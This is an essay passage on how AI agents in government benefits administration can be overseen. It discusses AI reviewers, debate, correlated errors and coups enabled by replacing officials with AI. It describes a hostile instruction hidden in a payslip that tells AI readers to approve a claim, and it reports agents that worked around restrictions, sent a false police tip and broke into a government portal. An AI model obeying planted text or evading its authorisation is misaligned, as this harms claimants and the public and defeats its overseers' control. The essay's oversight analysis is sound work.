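The amount of work alone makes it hard for people to check every step an agent takes. Suppose a department's agent decides 1,000 claims a day and takes 200 steps on each. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each step would get through about 5,000 in a seven-hour day, so the department would need 40 reviewers to read all 200,000 steps, and at that speed they would miss a lot.

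A gap in skill is harder to fix by hiring. Suppose an agent analyses 40,000 bank transfers between 300 companies and concludes that a man is running a benefit fraud. An investigator can confirm that any one transfer took place, but if she couldn't have done the analysis herself, she may not be able to tell whether the agent has mistaken a family business with seasonal wages for a criminal network. The agent's superior skill doesn't give it the right to decide, for the same reasons that a human expert's skill doesn't.

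Some expert work is easy to check. If a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Benefit calculations are similar once the facts and the reading of the law are settled. Conclusions that depend on weighing a large body of evidence are harder to check, because checking each part doesn't establish that the agent weighed the evidence sensibly or left nothing out.

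Having two AI systems argue in front of a less skilled reviewer can help her. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Two language models defended different answers and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In the fraud case, one model could argue that the transfers reveal a fraud while another looked for innocent explanations. The experiment is only partly comparable, because each question had one correct answer and the story contained the evidence for it. In a real investigation, the decisive document may be missing from the file.

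Another remedy is an AI reviewer that checks the agent's work. It can read all 200,000 steps, but it is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the reviewer misses every error caused by a misunderstanding they share but catches 80% of the others.

| Errors from a shared misunderstanding | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
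| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 8 | 42 |

Shared errors seem to be common. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results may not carry over to benefit claims, but a department shouldn't assume that buying the reviewer from a second vendor makes it independent.

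It can make the reviewer more independent in other ways. The reviewer, like a human one, should work from the original documents instead of the agent's summary. The reviewer could also have a different task from the agent, such as making the best case for paying a claim that the agent would refuse. Neither measure deals fully with deliberate attacks. A fraudster might hide a line of text in a payslip telling any AI system that reads it to approve the claim, and both systems might follow the instruction. The organisations in the OECD study called such attacks an unsolved problem.

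People also need to check cases where the two systems agree. In the second row of the table, all 30 remaining errors are in decisions that the reviewer accepted, so officials who looked only at disagreements would never find them. To find them, officials would have to investigate a random sample from scratch. If nobody has the skill to do that, the department has no independent evidence that either system is right, however often they agree.

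It also matters who controls the reviewer. A department under pressure to save money could adjust the reviewer to flag fewer refusals. An ombudsman or tribunal would have less reason to do so, provided it had its own budget and staff who understood the system.

### One system in many offices

In Lazar's example, Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions. A shared platform for agents could give someone similar influence over permits, pensions and inspections. The UAE's platform, FedAI, will let ministries build and run agents without each creating its own system. Its first partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

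When ministries share an AI platform, one security fix can protect all of them, and auditors have fewer systems to learn. But anyone who can change the platform's standard instructions can change decisions in many ministries at once. The company that supplies the underlying model might also change decisions by accident when it releases an update.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong anyone by itself, but that it matters morally if the same error occurs everywhere. An applicant rejected by one employer for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses the same algorithm, or different algorithms that learned from the same data, the same silly reason can shut her out of a whole field of work.

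Suppose five public bodies each wrongly refuse 5% of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same eligible applicant is about one in three million. If all five use the same model and it misreads foreign documents, they may all refuse everyone who has such documents. The total number of wrong refusals could be the same in both cases, but in the second the same 5% of eligible applicants receive all of them.

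Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to decisions, so that the same people don't always lose. This could work for job interviews, where employers turn away many good applicants anyway. It is less suitable for benefits, because an eligible person has a right to the money and shouldn't depend on a lottery. A government could instead have an official take a fresh look at anyone the same model has already refused elsewhere. To find those people, it would need to link records across agencies, which has its own dangers, as the Dutch SyRI system showed.

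### Losing the people who could refuse

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Others resist more quietly. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the agency that ran Robodebt, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. Her warning did not stop the scheme, which continued for more than two years, but it left the Royal Commission with evidence a program would not have produced.

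A leader needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by letting the leader replace them with loyal AI systems. The argument also applies to less dramatic abuses, such as cutting off benefits in districts that voted for the opposition.

Suppose 50 officials must help to carry out such an order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or alerting a journalist. If they act independently, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will. If copies of one model with the same 5% chance replace them all, the overall chance stays close to 5%, because the copies tend to act alike. Real officials influence one another, and one refusal may not stop the order, but replacing many people with one model still removes many separate chances for somebody to object.

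A developer could reverse this disadvantage by training the model to refuse unlawful orders reliably. A model has no mortgage to pay or pension to lose, so it might refuse more consistently than frightened officials do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their principals only within the law and refuse to break a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

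The difficulty is who decides what is lawful. An agent that accepted the cabinet proposal, which indicated that Robodebt needed no new legislation, would have sent out the debt notices, while one that relied on its own reading of the statute might have refused, and would have been right. But if a model can block an elected government's policy because of its own reading of a disputed law, both the model and the company that trained it have a power that no one authorised.

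Military law offers a partial solution, since soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order but may not disobey just because they have doubts. An agent could likewise refuse an instruction that plainly breaks the law or defies a court ruling. If the law is uncertain, it could require a named official's approval and automatically notify an ombudsman or auditor. For Robodebt, that might have alerted someone outside the departments concerned to the government lawyers' contrary advice. The courts would still make the final decision about the law.

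Checks on AI agents in government fail if the government can quietly retrain an agent or replace it with one that obeys. Changing a line of an agent's instructions may not attract the attention that dismissing 50 officials would. An outside body would have to record every change, and the risk of unnoticed changes may alone be enough reason to leave some decisions, such as ordering an arrest, to people.

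### Rules written by AI companies

Developers already write rules that decide what their models will refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and that using AI in their place could remove the check their refusal provides. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as one of those "many hands" might have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, it asks Claude to consider whether people gained it through a fair process, whether it is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether they use it openly.

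Those considerations resemble several of the standards in political philosophy. But a model has to apply them to a particular request, often with no way to check what its user says. An official could describe an unlawful order as routine and split it into steps that each look harmless.

The constitution generally gives Anthropic the most trust, followed by the "operator" who builds a service with Claude, and then the user. This isn't a strict ranking. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does but can't make it help with clearly illegal discrimination against users. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. It should put support for legitimate human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgements if they conflict. It may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage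 to resist correction.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a new version of the company's Model Spec in October. Earlier versions set out a chain of command that put OpenAI's rules first, developers' instructions second and users' instructions third. The new version starts from five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under this version, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI's reason for the change is that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

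Both companies therefore put some of their own limits ahead of a customer's wishes, even a government's, but they differ in emphasis. OpenAI starts from what people intend, which leaves open whose intent an AI agent administering benefits should follow when a minister's wishes conflict with the statute. Anthropic gives more explicit weight to the model's ethical judgement, so its approach depends heavily on how good that judgement is.

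A claimant has a weak position under either approach. She may count as a user and receive some protection if the agent talks to her, but she is a third party if it only reads her file. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should still care about her interests then, but it doesn't have to follow her instructions and should treat a request in her letter as information. This is sensible, since otherwise any claimant could order the agent to pay, but it means her protection has to come mainly from the law and the department's instructions.

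Governments have begun to object to the limits AI companies set on how their models are used. In February 2026 the US defence department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

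Lazar's complaint about Apple and Google seems to apply to Anthropic here, since a private company was limiting what a democratic government could do. But a seller may generally refuse to supply something, and the government remained free to buy from another company. The complaint is stronger when a department can't easily switch suppliers, or when the supplier can change its limits without telling anyone. A legislature could reduce both problems by writing the most important limits into law, including those that bind the government itself, and by requiring companies to disclose changes to the rules of models that public bodies use.

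### Whether agents stay within their authorisation

Written rules help only if agents follow them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including those of some US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

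In one of these cases, an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal and gained enough access to write files to its server. OpenAI had asked the agent, as part of an internal test, to find figures on the country's spending on medicines (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The Australian government has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later.

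These incidents are good evidence that an agent with an ordinary task can treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. In a public agency, that restriction might be a statute. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to see a claimant's bank records could look for the same information in another department's database. The incidents don't show how often agents exceed their authority, because the number of tasks agents completed properly is unknown. They also happened in companies' tests and internal work, where agents may have had more freedom than a benefits department would allow.

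So a department has to build limits into the systems that an agent uses, not just tell the agent what it may not do. For example, the payment system could reject any debt collection that lacks an official's separate approval. The Australian case suggests that even this may not be enough, since the agent obtained access that nobody had given it. The department would also need a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter, and somebody to check it every day. An agent that decides 1,000 claims a day would decide 54,000 if it went unnoticed for 54 days.
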